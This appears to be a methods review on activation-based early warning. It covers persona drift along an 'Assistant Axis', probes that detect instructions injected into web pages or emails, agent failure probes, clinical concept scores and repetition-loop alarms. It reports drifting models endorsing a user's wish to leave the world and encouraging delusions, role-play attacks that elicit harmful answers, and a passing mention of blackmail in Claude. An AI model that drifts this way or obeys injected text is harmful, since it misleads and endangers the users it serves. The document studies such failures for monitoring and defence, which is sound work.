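The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. Another language model judged how fully each answer adopted the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the answers that adopted the role sufficiently. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average for the roles it fully adopted. A high score means that the model is close to its usual character,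 so a falling score is the warning sign.

They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens and projected the average onto the axis, which gave one level score per turn. Three other language models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The scores stayed in the Assistant's range in conversations about coding and writing. They fell much further when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness. All three models tested showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

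Each point on the curves averages only the conversations that lasted to that turn. If coding conversations end early and the most intense emotional ones continue, part of the change could come from which conversations remain. Plotting only conversations of the same length would remove this problem.

Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the reply's score, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position, although that message also depends on the conversation so far. The downward curve may therefore reflect increasingly emotional messages more than a movement that builds up inside the model.

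The low figure for changes is roughly to be expected. If a message explains 65% of the variance in the level, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, then in a simple linear model the latest message would explain about 12% of the variance in the change. This share is lower because the change also depends on the previous message and includes the unexplained variation of two replies instead of one.

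### Do low scores come before harmful replies?

Lu and colleagues tracked the scores over long conversations, but counted harmful replies in a separate experiment with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they instructed the model to play one of the 275 roles and asked it one of ten harmless questions. In the second, they gave it one of 440 harmful requests, such as a question about how to carry out a ransomware attack. They then compared the score of each of the 2,750 first replies with the share of harmful answers to the 440 requests that followed it.

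Lower scores were associated with more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The 2,750 first turns come from only 275 roles, but even if each role counts once, a correlation of 0.39 is more than six standard errors from zero. The score comes before the harmful reply, unlike the kidney scores, which were taken at the hour of injury.

The correlation leaves at least 73% of the variance in harmful answers unexplained. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Scores near the Assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harm, so a high score is more informative than a low one. The role instruction also remained in place for the second turn, so it could have affected the answer directly. The experiment shows that the score helps predict harm in the next reply, but not that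 gradual drift has the same effect as a role instruction.

Scores from individual conversations come closer to an early warning. In one conversation, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. The score fell slowly over many turns, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen began with cautious statements about its own awareness, and its score also went through a long decline before it ended up encouraging a user's delusions. Scores can also recover. After a prompt had made Qwen play a broker who deals in insider information, a series of requests for ordinary explanations brought its score back to the normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Lu and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate drift, so we can't tell from them how often a similar decline is harmless.

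The researchers also used the score to intervene. With a minimum $\tau$ and an axis $v$ of length one, they replaced each activation $h$ by

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 2, the formula adds 0.8 units along the axis to a projection of 1.2 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the best settings reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. These settings put $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the scores in the role-playing data, close to the average for the model's normal answers. That threshold makes sense for a small correction, but if it were used as an alarm, it would go off during a large share of normal replies.

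Lu and colleagues plotted only the levels of the scores, and calculated changes between turns only for the regression. As in the emotion study, the main text has no null from shuffled labels. The closest substitute is a comparison between the Assistant Axis and the direction along which the role vectors vary most. The two are similar in every model.

### Subtraction to detect injected instructions

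Two years earlier, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) had applied activation differences to a security problem in *Get my drift?*. Language models often process web pages or emails on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in these texts, and the model may follow them instead of the user's request. The researchers call this task drift.

They recorded the activation at the last token twice, once after the user's request alone and once after the request and the external text. With $h_\ell$ as the activation in layer $\ell$, the difference is

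$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{request and text}) - h_\ell(\text{request}).$$

Both inputs use the same template, which ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. Both therefore end in the same token, so the difference reflects what the external text added. This avoids much of the trouble with subtracting two arbitrary tokens. Abdelnabi and colleagues later found that the template may not be necessary for good results.

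For training, they took paragraphs from a set of reading-comprehension questions and inserted an extra task at the start, middle or end of some of them. The untouched paragraphs served as controls. A linear classifier trained on the differences reached an AUROC above 0.99 on six language models. The test data included malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), neither of which appeared in the training data. Because inserting a task makes a text longer, the researchers also tested on longer passages to check that the classifier wasn't just measuring length.

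The method resembles the difference strategy that Mincu and colleagues tried, with a start point before the external text and an end point after it. However, it gives one result per text rather than a curve over time. It can raise an alarm before the model starts its answer, but only once the instruction is in the input. The work appeared at a 2025 conference on machine-learning security, and Microsoft's *TaskTracker* page provides the software and, on request, the activations.

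### Labels for every step of an agent's work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, so a natural time step is one action and the response to it. Labeling these steps is difficult because the final result does not show where the agent went wrong. An agent may fail after ten steps even though the first six were sensible.

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) estimated each step's prospects by letting the agent continue from that point many times and averaging the final rewards. They then turned these averages into labels with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new value with a set of known cases. Suppose the known cases are 99 successful and 99 failing steps, and a new step has an average reward of 0.7. If 29 of the successful steps scored 0.7 or less, the p-value for success is $(29+1)/100 = 0.30$. If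 4 of the failing steps scored 0.7 or more, the p-value for failure is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, the step is labeled successful because only the p-value for failure is low enough to reject that outcome. If both p-values were above 0.10, the step would get no label.

The rule limits each kind of labeling error to 10% if the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones. Kaur and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B in two simulated environments, training a separate linear classifier on level activations at the last token for every layer and time step. In ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, accuracy was 83 to 100% on familiar kinds of task and mostly 73 to 100% on new ones, with one result at 50%. In AlfWorld, a set of household chores, accuracy was 60 to 95%.

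Many of the ScienceWorld percentages are multiples of one-eleventh or one-twelfth, which suggests that some steps had only about a dozen labeled cases. A result of 92% could then mean a single error. Each step also has its own classifier, so the scores can't be plotted as a curve along one direction. A change between steps 3 and 4 could come from the classifiers rather than the agent. The main text gives no results for shuffled labels. Steering towards success at step 3 improved performance by 1.1%, compared with 2.8 to 6.8% for three more resource-intensive methods.

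*Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) tests advance warning more directly. It reports that linear classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted an agent's failure in AlfWorld three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far above the results from shuffled labels, random projections and the agent's visible behavior. Failing agents may take more steps, so the researchers removed every linear trace of the step number from the activations. The AUROC remained at 0.939 or higher in every layer.

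## Ruling out other reasons for a rising score

*Goal-Drift Probes* removed the step number from an agent's activations, which guards against the possibility that the score rises only because failing runs are longer. Other explanations are just as plausible. The permutation tests make chance unlikely, but they cannot show that a direction measures the concept it is named after, or that a rise reflects the patient's condition rather than the doctors' reaction to it.

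### When the outcome defines the concept

Mincu and colleagues deliberately used a circular definition of the kidney-injury concept, based on the outcome itself, so a score along the concept's direction should rise before an injury. The rise confirms that the method works on real records as well as artificial series, but it is not evidence that the network represents a separate, earlier sign of illness.

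Such a direction is in effect a second risk model that uses activations instead of the raw record. In a network's last layer, an analyst can measure how much the direction overlaps with the network's own risk estimate. That estimate is typically $p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are the output weights and offset, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which the concept classifier also uses to produce a probability. If the concept direction is almost parallel to $w$, the level score is little more than the risk estimate on another scale. In earlier layers, the sign of overlap is a concept curve that follows the risk estimate hour by hour.

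Circularity can also be partial, as when an analyst learns an infection direction by comparing infected patients who later had a kidney injury with uninfected patients who did not. The direction will point partly towards injury, so its score will rise even before injuries unrelated to infection. The NSAID design avoids this because the patients in both groups go on to have an injury. Learning the direction only from sequences without the event also avoids it.

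Jennah and colleagues did this with their heart recordings. Irregular heartbeats are a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a direction for irregular timing could just separate fibrillation from normal rhythm. They therefore learned each direction again from windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine combinations of concept and layer gave the same result as before. For irregular timing in the deepest layer, the effect on the output changed from negative to positive. Of the other two effects, one lost significance and one became significant.

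The second version isn't necessarily the right one, because changing the training windows can shift a direction for other reasons. An unchanged result rules out the outcome label as the source, but not differences between patients or recording conditions.

The emotion vectors in Claude do not have this circularity problem, because they came from stories about emotions, not transcripts of blackmail. A "blackmail" direction learned from those transcripts would be as circular as the kidney-injury direction.

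### Time since the start of the sequence

Activations may drift as a sequence gets longer, though the size of this drift in the kidney model is unknown. If a concept direction points partly along the drift, scores will rise in everyone who stays long enough.

Under steady drift, a level score keeps rising while a difference score stays constant. If drift adds 0.02 per hour to the projection, the level score rises by 2 over 100 hours, but a difference score with a 24-hour lag stays at 0.48 and rises only if the drift speeds up. A steadily rising level score alongside a flat, positive difference score therefore suggests drift.

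To check for drift, the analyst compares each score with those of event-free sequences at the same position:

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m_t}{d_t}.$$

In $z_t = (s_t - m_t)/d_t$, $s_t$ is the patient's score at hour $t$, and $m_t$ and $d_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the event-free patients' scores at that hour. Suppose a patient's score rises from 0.9 at hour 30 to 2.4 at hour 78. If the event-free mean rises from 0.8 to 2.0 over the same hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $z_t$ only increases from 0.2 to 0.8, because most of the patient's rise matches the average rise among event-free patients.

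The average at hour 78 includes only patients who are still in the hospital, and they tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. That average is the right comparison for judging whether one patient stands out at that point. But it can rise because healthier patients leave, so it does not measure drift alone. Matching on time to injury when learning a direction does not remove drift from the scores of new patients.

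Choosing hours by counting back from the event can also introduce bias. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) show in *Temporal bias in case-control design* that studies can overemphasize features close to the outcome when the period they examine doesn't represent the information doctors have while making a diagnosis. A direction learned from the last 24 hours before an injury may have the same bias, because a doctor doesn't know at the time which 24 hours those are. Scoring every hour of event-free stays, not just one reference hour, gives a more realistic comparison.

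*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule based only on response length separated failing from healthy responses almost perfectly, although it can never warn before the failure begins. But removing every trace of elapsed time can also remove real signal, for example if patients really are at greater risk on their fifth day.

### Doctors who already suspect the illness

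The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial tool that many US hospitals use to flag patients at risk of sepsis. Although it is a logistic regression with no hidden activations, it shows what can go wrong when a model learns from data that doctors generate. It calculates a risk score from the health record every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The last two columns use the hospital's alert threshold.

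| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the doctors' first response | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A first response is an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. Before the first response, the model did no better than guessing, and the share of its flags that were correct roughly matched the share of stays with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that data on tests and treatments can make a model accurate but reach the record too late to help doctors act sooner.

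Copying the doctors explains only part of the Epic model's drop in AUROC. The records of sepsis patients contained a median of 22 orders at the first response and 79 when the patients met the criteria, so the model also had less information at the earlier point. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop could have occurred without any use of the orders.

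The way patients were compared could also have lowered both figures. If patients without sepsis were scored over their whole stay, they had more time to reach a high maximum score than sepsis patients, whose scores stopped at the first order. This could explain an AUROC below 0.5, and comparing patients over the same hours since admission would remove the effect.

A direction learned from antibiotic orders could fail in the same way. A doctor thinks a patient looks unwell and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and an antibiotic. Once these orders enter the record, the network's activation shifts. If the concept group consists of patients on antibiotics, the direction will include this shift, and a new patient's score will rise when the staff act on their suspicion. The patient usually meets the formal criteria only after that, so the rise looks like an early warning.

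A score that only detects the antibiotic prescription could appear to give seven hours' warning of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read case descriptions based on eight real sepsis patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis.

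The kidney network does respond to such entries. Nafcillin, one of the drugs in the antibiotics concept, is among the fifteen inputs with the highest average gradients. The patient whose antibiotics score stayed flat at the prescription is a counterexample, but we don't know how typical that patient was.

Aligning the curves on the first order instead of the onset shows whether the rise begins before anyone responds. The analyst can also run the network with the orders and their presence flags blanked out. If the rise disappears, the orders probably caused it. But the network was not trained on such records, so its activations may change in unexpected ways. Retraining it without orders avoids this problem but takes more computation. Even then, the data may still reflect staff suspicion, because nurses more often check patients they are worried about.

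In conversations with a language model, a user may notice a problem and complain. A score that rises only after the complaint gives the user no warning.

### Concepts that overlap

Mincu and colleagues warn that a missed confounder can produce a significant direction even when the groups are matched. For example, infection and general deterioration often occur together, so a direction for one may partly measure the other.

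In *Explaining Explainability*, a direction is entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples with that concept from examples without it. The paper demonstrates this with artificial images of shapes that vary in color and texture. When color and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When all red shapes were triangles but some triangles were other colors, the directions had a small positive cosine similarity. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two directions were almost the same.

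Even the small overlap produced a misleading score. In the version where only triangles could be red, the researchers tested which concepts raised the network's output for "striped triangles". Red had a high TCAV score, although color is irrelevant to that class. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably didn't rely on red.

A concept's score can also rise because a mutually exclusive concept disappears. For example, the direction for red pointed partly away from blue and green, so losing blue can raise the red score. Similarly, if few patients in the training data had both an infection and planned surgery, an infection score might rise as the signs of recent surgery fade.

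The simplest correction is to project out the rival direction. If $v$ is the concept direction and $u$ is the rival's, both of length one, the corrected direction is

$$v' = \frac{v - (v \cdot u)\,u}{\lVert v - (v \cdot u)\,u \rVert}.$$

Suppose the cosine between the infection and deterioration directions is 0.8. A patient who moves 3 units along the deterioration direction gains 2.4 on the infection score without having an infection. On the corrected direction, the gain is zero. But a patient who moves 3 units along the original infection direction gains 1.8 instead of 3, so random fluctuations can hide a real infection more easily.

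The rival's mean difference is a safer choice of direction here than its classifier weights, because the aim is to remove the movement the rival causes.

With many concepts, an analyst can learn all the directions together and penalize overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, such as beards and neckties, and for the body parts of artificial birds. They minimized

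$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \left(v_i \cdot v_j - \delta_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ measures how poorly the directions fit their concepts, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The second term is zero when all the directions have length one and are perpendicular. In two image networks, the directions became almost perpendicular, while their AUROC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. With a very large $\alpha$, the directions would be perpendicular but meaningless, so the researchers monitored the AUROC during training.

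If infection causes deterioration, making the infection direction perpendicular to the deterioration direction removes part of the infection signal. Plotting both scores without this change avoids the loss. An infection score that starts rising ten hours before the deterioration score is better evidence of infection than one that starts rising at the same time.

Learning a direction for the rival is often easy. *Explaining Explainability* also covers a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers identified incidental features, such as a ruler in the photograph, with 80 to 90% accuracy. For medical features, they reached only 60 to 75% even when the controls were photographs that lacked the feature, and 50 to 65% when the controls were random photographs. Incidental features this easy to detect can readily influence a direction meant to capture something medical.

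### Choices made after seeing the curve

Mincu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because an analyst may adjust how a direction is built until the concept appears. For kidney injury, they tried four combinations of window and training strategy in each of three layers, which gave 12 directions. With three lags and two possible control groups, these would produce 72 curves. If each curve had an independent 5% chance of a convincing but meaningless rise, the chance of at least one would be 98%. Real curves are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

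A permutation test cannot account for analyses that someone tried but didn't record. It is safer to fix the groups, window, layer, lag and definition of a rise in advance, then test them once on held-out sequences. If some choices must depend on the data, the analyst needs three separate sets of patients: one to learn the directions, one to choose among them and one to test the result. A colleague can also hide which curves end in an event until the definition of a rise is final.

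Mincu and colleagues only partly followed this approach. They used patients from the test set both to compare strategies for the kidney-injury direction and to report its scores. The bias is probably small because they chose the strategy by accuracy rather than by the shape of the curve. For antibiotics, they reused the strategy and window that had worked best before, which left less room for tuning.

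If the rise appears with a 24-hour lag but disappears at 20 or 28 hours, or appears with one reasonable control group but not another, the analyst may have chosen settings that produce a rise from noise.

### A concept that the prediction does not use

If the prediction doesn't depend on a concept, a rise in the concept's score doesn't explain the model's alert, even when the concept really is present. To test for influence, Mincu and colleagues calculated conceptual sensitivity at every time step:

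$$CS_t = \nabla h(a_t) \cdot v.$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network that turns the activation into the output. The gradient $\nabla h(a_t)$ lists how steeply the output changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with the concept direction gives the slope of the output along that direction.

A projection measures where the activation is along a concept direction, or how far it has moved, but it can't show whether that movement affects the output. A gradient helps here because it measures how a small further movement would change the output. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first of two numbers in its activation, and a concept direction is (0, 1). If the activation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 5), the level score rises by 5, but the output stays the same and the sensitivity is zero throughout.

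In the artificial series, the output for the second concept's label behaved as expected. Its sensitivity to that concept was low before the change point and became positive there, while its sensitivity to the first concept stayed close to zero at every step. The same held with the two concepts reversed.

The paper plots the hospital results but gives no numbers in the text. Sensitivity to kidney injury was positive for all the patients and times examined, as expected for a circular concept. NSAIDs had a small effect at the time of injury, with no clear pattern. According to Mincu and colleagues, the direction may represent NSAIDs poorly, or the model may hardly use it. They report that antibiotics influenced the predictions but do not say how much.

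Low sensitivity can be misleading, because they took the gradient of the risk estimate after the sigmoid. If $z$ is the number that enters the sigmoid and $p$ is the resulting probability, the chain rule gives

$$CS = p(1-p)\,(\nabla z \cdot v).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero at both ends, where the sigmoid saturates (flattens out). If $\nabla z \cdot v$ is 2, the sensitivity is 0.50 at a risk of 50%, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. Sensitivity is therefore close to zero for a patient whose predicted risk of injury is close to 100%, even if the concept is the reason the risk is so high. Mincu and colleagues noticed that sensitivity highlights the moments when a prediction changes. Taking the gradient of $z$ instead removes the factor, but the result is no longer a change in probability.

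Several of the same researchers addressed this problem in a follow-up. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, proposed integrated conceptual sensitivity, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. If the baseline is the same activation with $\lambda$ units of the concept removed, the result is simply

$$h(a) - h(a - \lambda v).$$

Suppose $z$ is 4, which gives a risk of 98%, and each unit along the concept direction adds 2 to $z$. The sensitivity of the risk to the concept is only 0.035 per unit at this point, but removing two units of the concept lowers $z$ to 0 and the risk to 50%, so the concept accounts for 48 percentage points of the risk.

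A concept that the network doesn't use can also appear influential. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green at random, and the network classified every test image correctly. The TCAV score for color was still significant in two of the three layers, because TCAV counts how often the sensitivity is positive and ignores its size. The integrated scores were close to zero for color and around 50 percentage points in either direction for orientation. An analyst should therefore report the size of the effect and compare it with permuted-label directions, as Schrouff and colleagues did.

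The sign can also differ between layers, so one layer is not enough to decide whether a concept raises or lowers the risk. In *Explaining Explainability*, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the output for one class in one layer and lower it in another, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Jennah and colleagues saw similar reversals in their original network, where irregular heartbeats had a positive effect in the early layer and a negative one in the middle layer.

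Steering can test larger movements than a gradient can. The "angry" vector in Claude increased blackmail at low strengths and reduced it at higher ones, while a gradient would have shown only the initial increase. Steering can also reveal delayed effects. Conceptual sensitivity covers only the output at the same time step, but in a recurrent network, a change at hour 40 could affect the predicted risk at hour 60. Mincu and colleagues note that their measure doesn't link changes in a concept over time to changes in the prediction, and they did not steer the kidney model.

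Erogullari and colleagues point out that steering a face along a "necktie" direction can also add a mustache, because the two concepts overlap. Steering too far can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Steering equally far along random directions shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the activations.

### Explanations and checks

| Other explanation | How it shows | Check |
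|---|---|---|
| The outcome defines the concept | The score closely follows the model's own risk estimate | Learn the direction again from sequences without the event |
| Elapsed time | Scores also rise in event-free sequences | Compare with event-free sequences at the same position |
| Human suspicion | The rise begins at or after the first order, test or complaint | Align curves on the first response, and repeat the analysis without the orders |
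| An overlapping concept | Two directions have a high cosine, and their scores rise together | Plot the rival's score, and project out its direction |
| Tuning | The rise depends on one particular window, lag or control group | Fix the choices in advance, and test them once on held-out sequences |
| A concept that is present but unused | The score rises, but the output hardly changes with movement along the direction | Measure conceptual sensitivity before the sigmoid, remove the concept, or steer |

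## From a rising score to an early warning

A concept score can pass all of these checks and still make a poor alarm. A researcher who aligns the curves of patients who had an injury already knows the outcome, but a doctor who sees the score rise doesn't know whether an injury will follow. How often one follows depends on what share of all patients have an injury and how often the score rises in those who don't, and the aligned curves show neither.

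### The chance of an event after a rise

Suppose a score crosses its alarm threshold before 60% of events and in 5% of the sequences without one. If 100 of 1,000 patients go on to have an injury, the alarm goes off for 60 of them and for 45 of the other 900, so 57% of alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have an injury, the same score and threshold set off the alarm for 6 of them and for about 50 of the other 990, so only 11% of alarms are correct.

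With $s$ as the share of events caught, $f$ as the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ as the share of sequences with an event, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by $s/f$, which is 12 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 12 to 99. If 1% of sequences have an event, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.6%, with just as many events caught, for half of all alarms to be right.

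Curves aligned on the event can at best provide an estimate of $s$, so we can't use the kidney patients whose scores climbed before an injury to work out how likely an injury is for the next patient whose score climbs. Confusing $s$ with that chance is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, named for prosecutors who treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a matching person is innocent.

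Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, describe how the mistake arises when researchers study historical collapses, such as the death of a coral reef. Statistics that ecologists treat as warning signs can rise even before a collapse that happens purely by chance. Such a system must first wander unusually far from its normal state, so researchers who select cases of collapse also select cases of unusual wandering. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large departure from the normal state can mislead in the same way, whether or not a collapse follows.

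*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times without a crash following. An analyst who looked only at crashes would have missed those seven false alarms and seen a perfect record.

The warning signs in this research are not concept scores. They are variance and autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own recent past, and they rest on the idea that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If $x_t$ is the system's distance from equilibrium, $\varphi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then

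$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

When $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples while the average stays the same. A concept score gives warning when its average changes, and no theory of tipping points implies that the average should change before an event. An analyst could also compute the variance and autocorrelation of a concept score, but would first need a reason to think that the patient or the language model has this kind of tipping point.

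These signs can be wrong even in ecology and climate science. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, notes that variance can rise when no transition is coming and can fail to rise before one. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signs but never go through a transition. Concept scores don't have these particular weaknesses, but they are fully subject to the selection problem.

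### Fixing the alarm before the test

To test how good an alarm is, an analyst has to fix every part of it in advance and run it on new sequences, including those without an event. De Negri and colleagues' PREWARN procedure does this for language models, and the same steps work for hospital records.

The analyst must first determine when the event began, without looking at the score. If this onset is marked too late, detections of an event already under way look like early warnings. De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops, in which a language model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. They had Claude Sonnet 5 mark the start of each loop, and human reviewers then checked every test response that had reached the limit. For ten responses from one model, Claude had placed the start 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did, so an alarm raised between those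 two points would have been wrongly counted as an early warning.

The analyst sets the threshold using event-free sequences that were not used in training. With 200 event-free patients and a false-alarm limit of 5%, at most ten may raise an alarm. The analyst records each patient's highest score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh highest of these 200 values. Each patient counts once, however long the stay, so the limit already accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm. The threshold then stays fixed for the test sequences, where the actual false-alarm rate may differ.

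An alarm can go off at the first score above the threshold or only after several in a row, which filters out brief spikes. If the threshold is 2 and the rule requires three consecutive steps, the scores 2.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 trigger an alarm at the fifth step. The analyst has to set the threshold separately for each rule. Requiring more consecutive steps usually allows a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the alarm can't go off until the scores have stayed above the threshold for that many steps.

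This rule works less well with difference scores, because a single jump keeps them high for the length of the lag. With a 24-hour lag, a six-hour requirement does little to separate a momentary change from a sustained one, and a requirement of more than 24 hours would miss the jump.

Lead time also needs an upper limit, because a false alarm on the day of admission would otherwise count as a very early warning of an injury two weeks later. According to De Negri and colleagues, Winterhalder and colleagues (2003) addressed this in seizure prediction by reporting sensitivity and the rate of false predictions for a stated prediction horizon and occurrence period. The horizon is the minimum time between an alarm and the seizure, which leaves time to act. The occurrence period is the window after the horizon in which the seizure should begin. With a 10-minute horizon and a 30-minute occurrence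 period, an alarm at 2:00 is correct if a seizure starts between 2:10 and 2:40.

The longer the occurrence period, the easier it is for an alarm to be right by luck. If alarms come at random, at an average of 0.15 per hour, a 30-minute occurrence period gives each seizure a 7% chance of falling within 30 minutes after an alarm. With a five-hour period, the chance is 53%. A sensitivity of 60% would therefore be impressive with the 30-minute period but only slightly better than chance with the five-hour one.

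Intensive care has a similar convention. Hyland and colleagues (2020) predicted circulatory failure and counted an event as caught if an alarm came within a set window before it. They reported the precision of the alarms and the number per patient-hour at a fixed share of events caught, again according to De Negri and colleagues. The number per patient-hour matters to staff because one patient can set off the same alarm many times, and a rate per patient would not show these repeats.

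All these figures need a comparison with random alarms under the same budget. PREWARN's random baseline raises an alarm at each step with a fixed probability $q$, chosen so that the expected share of event-free sequences with an alarm equals the budget. For sequences of 100 steps and a budget of 5%, $1-(1-q)^{100} = 0.05$ gives $q \approx 0.0005$. Some of these random alarms will precede an onset just because the onset comes late in the sequence.

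### Warning of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to versions of Apertus, Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts in mathematics, programming, medicine and other subjects. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses ended in a loop, as did 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

Their probes are linear classifiers that read one layer at every token:

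$$s_t = \sigma\left(w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(a_t) + b\right).$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ normalizes the activation $a_t$ to a standard scale and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so the result is a trained level score along the direction $w$. The researchers labeled every token from 256 tokens before the onset as positive, so the probe learned to respond before any repetition was visible. Like the kidney-injury direction, $w$ comes from the outcome rather than from a human concept such as "confusion". The study therefore tests whether activations can give early warning of a loop, but not whether a separate concept can.

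The table gives results for a false-alarm budget of 5%. The repetition measure is the share of short word sequences in the recent text that have appeared before, and it needs no training. The rows for all loops give the share of loops that raised an alarm multiplied by the share of those alarms that came early.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged loops with first alarm before onset, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
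| Flagged loops with first alarm before onset, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| All loops with first alarm before onset, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| All loops with first alarm before onset, repetition measure | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| All loops with first alarm before onset, random alarms | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Median first alarm, probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Healthy responses with an alarm, probe | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

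The probe warns of most loops in advance on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral it usually responds only after the loop has begun. De Negri and colleagues compare probes with random alarms only on flagged loops, which understates the difference because random alarms miss about two thirds of loops. When all loops are counted, the repetition measure, which is untrained, warns of three to four times as many loops as random alarms do, although the paper concludes that no untrained method warns much more often than random alarms. On Mistral, the repetition measure comes within six percentage points of the probe.

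Because loops are rare, many early alarms are false. Of the first alarms the probe raises before any loop has begun, about 28% on Apertus, 48% on Llama and 32% on Mistral come from responses that later loop. That may be good enough if acting on an alarm takes little effort, such as generating the answer again, but not if a person has to read the text each time. The true figures could be somewhat better, because the researchers counted a response as healthy if it looped for a while and then ended normally.

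The false-alarm budget makes a large difference. At 1%, the probe's first alarm precedes the onset in 43% of flagged loops on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. At 10%, the figures are 75%, 72% and 38%. A lead time or detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

### Equal AUROC, different timing

The rule based only on length, which raises an alarm at the last permitted token, had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models but never gave advance warning. AUROC can't distinguish this rule from a useful probe because the evaluation reduces each response to its highest score, regardless of when that score occurs.

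De Negri and colleagues showed how little AUROC restricts the timing of alarms by rearranging a probe's scores. In one version, they shuffled the scores within each response, which moved many high values from the loop to the text before it. In another, they kept only each response's highest score. The AUROC stayed the same because neither change affects the highest score. With a budget of 1%, the shuffled scores gave an alarm before the onset in 95 to 96% of flagged loops, and the single scores did so in 1 to 2%. Neither version could run as a real monitor.

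An analyst who wants early warning should also choose the layer by its early alarms on validation data. On Apertus, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in every layer, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset in the best layer as in the worst.

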